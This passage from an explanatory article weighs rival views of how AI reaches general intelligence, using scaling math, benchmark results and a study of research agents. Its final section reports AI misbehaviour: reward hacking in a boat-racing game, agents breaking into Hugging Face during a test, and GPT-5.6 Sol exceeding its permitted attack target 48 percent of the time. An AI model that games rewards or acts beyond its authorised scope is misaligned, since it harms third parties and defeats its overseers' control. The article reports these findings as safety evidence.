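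DeepMind's Chinchilla formula suggests how such progress would continue. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes $2^{1/0.28}$, or about 12, times as much text, and halving the part that comes from limited model size takes $2^{1/0.34}$, or about 8, times as many parameters. The computing needed grows with parameters multiplied by tokens, so doing both takes about 90 times as much. Starting from the largest open training sets, it would also take about 480 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text. This view therefore predicts smooth progress that requires ever more computing and text, and a slowdown if developers can't get more out of the text they have. The formula doesn't predict when a model would reach general intelligence, because a small drop in loss can matter a lot for some abilities and very little for others.

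Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but even companies that depend on it are looking for alternatives. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation. He sees a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

Researchers disagree about what those ideas might be. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models and then founded Core Automation, thinks continual learning is one of the last missing pieces. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, thinks language models can only recombine what they have stored, and that they need explicit concepts they can revise after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, says that when an engineer asked for something strong, flexible and light, its system suggested a 3D-printed sheet structured like a butterfly's wing. But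 Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when a Transformer writer and her editor gave it the same problem. The result looked passable to them, though neither is an expert.

Hassabis's estimate will be hard to check even if developers reach AGI, because people could still argue about whether the last improvement was a big idea or just "some innovation".

### Passing quickly through the human level

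Nothing in self-play marks the human level, so there is no obvious reason for progress to slow down there. AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players within three days. Silver and Sutton expect something similar on a larger scale. They predict that experience will become the main way AI systems improve, and that the amount of data from experience will eventually far exceed the amount of human data, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* quotes Silver comparing self-teaching systems to a renewable fuel, because they could keep learning without limit. He expects a superintelligence to discover new forms of science, technology, government and economics by itself.

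Byrnes predicts an even more sudden change. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a new, brain-like kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years, and perhaps in a single training run. He thinks this would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates millions of person-years for the same gain in ability. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks on perhaps ten ordinary data-centre chips. In 2025, he said such a system was "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

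He reasons that if a system can reach human level without imitating people, it should need only more training time and a little more research to surpass that level, as AlphaZero did.

A commenter on the post replied that even Go programs took years to pass through the human range. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to slightly above the best while the total computing used less than tripled, but this covers only the top of the human range. The commenter estimated that going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above it, would take 30 to 300 times as much computing.

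Around the level of the best humans, the commenter expects each tenfold increase in computing to add about 1.2 standard deviations for AI systems in general. If that rate held throughout, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take $10^{5.5/1.2}$, or about 38,000, times as much computing. The commenter also expects early versions of a brain-like system to be inefficient, need huge computing clusters, and work in combination with language models. People would then have more warning than Byrnes expects.

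Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, raises a different doubt about a general learning algorithm copied from the brain. He told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, rather than at learning everything. An algorithm that copied those strengths might have no special advantage in predicting how a protein folds.

Byrnes's forecast is almost impossible to test in advance. He expects the new systems to look unimpressive until shortly before they become superintelligent, so the lack of impressive ones today isn't evidence against his forecast. His claim about language models is easier to test. He predicts they will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

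### One field at a time

If general ability depends on data from real work, it will arrive slowly as companies start using models in one industry after another. Reed expects this, and he thinks models' abilities will remain uneven for a long time. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, which says that one engineer typically spends a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness in a leading model. Reed doubts that developers who have to work this way are close to building an intelligence that can teach itself everything else.

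*AI 2027* predicts that fully automated coding would lead within a year to systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Reed expects automated research to raise test scores more than real ability, and thinks AI companies might have to run whole businesses themselves to get the data they need. Organisations that already have records of real work would then have more bargaining power than they realise.

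Patel's combined view also predicts uneven progress, with the fastest gains on tasks that are easy to check and repeat. But the skills learned on those tasks might then spread to other fields without separate deployment in each.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a test from Epoch AI made up of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in the test and cut the set from 50 problems to 43 in between, but those changes can explain at most a small part of the increase.

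ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is more relevant to general intelligence because it measures how well a system learns something new. The system gets an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent by ARC Prize's revised figures. The technology blog Noqta gives later scores of 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. In September, Astra reached 62.7 percent.

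Astra also got a widely reported score of 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both:

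| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the second harness than at its highest setting with the first, so much of the difference comes from how well the model can remember its earlier thinking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with that harness, which is the fair figure to compare with Sol's.

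The low scores in the spring may also have understated what models could learn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

With the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, because it thought AI systems would have to explore much more to solve the same games. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models always need more experience than people to learn a new task. It doesn't show that they learn efficiently overall, since Astra started with everything it had learned in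 training.

In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra built something like AlphaZero's method for itself. In one maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote programs to navigate, fight and predict the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Unlike AlphaZero, Astra had to work out the rules and write its own simulator. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, so a simulator can be exactly right. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the test lacks the complexity of the real world.

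### Research without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on work that no program could grade. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect when new data differed from its training data. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers.

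They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents were poor at deciding what to try and when to change course. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half their budget for model use and finished with papers that their own automated reviewer still rejected. When the reviews criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else.

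The experiment suggests that automatic training for research might lack a reliable verifier. Kirgis and colleagues note that a verifier that reliably judged AI research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The automated reviewers found many of the same faults as Kirgis and colleagues, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

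Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failure wasn't specific to one model. A more serious limitation is that both models are now old. They scored 1.5 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, far below Astra, and a newer model might do much better at research too. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some newer models.

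### How far the record separates the views

The clearest gains came on tasks whose answers a program can check, as the combined view predicts. This may be partly because progress is easier to measure on such tasks. If models had improved just as much at judging research ideas, no equally precise score would show it.

One later result suggests that models are also improving at tasks without exact answers. OpenAI asked about 100 users to write everyday tasks, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes, along with grading rules for each. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3 percent overall and Astra scored 80 percent. This counts against a strict version of Reed's view, in which models improve only where they have practised on real work. But OpenAI designed the test and graded its own model, and clear grading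 rules make even an everyday task partly checkable.

Other results fit Reed's prediction better. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* describes a test by Partly, a company that sells AI for car repair, of its own model against leading general ones. Partly's model identified the exact version of a car 19 times out of 20, while the best general model did so four times out of 20. Partly's first choice of replacement part was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Astra. Partly has an interest in the outcome, and its model could use licensed manufacturers' data while the others had the open web. The test therefore shows how valuable private records are, but not whether a general model could learn the job if it had them.

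PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. Sorting is also easy to check, so this result fits both the combined view and Reed's.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, responded to Astra's release by saying that AGI had arrived, which OpenAI did not claim. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Both Patel and Reed would expect that unevenness. They disagree about whether training on checkable tasks will eventually remove it, and one year of scores can't settle that.

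The record is less favourable to the idea that more text is enough. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent in less than six months, and the supply of human writing can't have grown much in that time. But the record doesn't show that pretraining has become less important. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as people intend). Companies disclose little about how they combine these methods, so we can't tell which one was responsible for Astra's success. It also doesn't test Silver's forecast, because Astra learned from human data.

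### Inherited norms and learned goals

The training method also affects how safe a system is likely to be. Marblestone thinks language models are probably easier to align than systems that learn entirely from their own experience. Human writing contains an approximation of human values, and models seem to pick up those values when they learn to predict the writing. He told the publication Transformer that the result is "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". He said we may have "dodged a bullet" by building commercial AI this way.

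A system that learns only from reward has no such starting point, so its behaviour depends much more on whether the reward captures what people want. In an early OpenAI experiment, programs learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. They drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A similar mistake would be far more serious in a system that ran a hospital or a power grid. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be much harder to align than language models and more prone to deceiving people.

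Pretraining on human text doesn't remove the problem, particularly when developers add a lot of reinforcement learning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra never did, but a good result on one of the developer's own tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.
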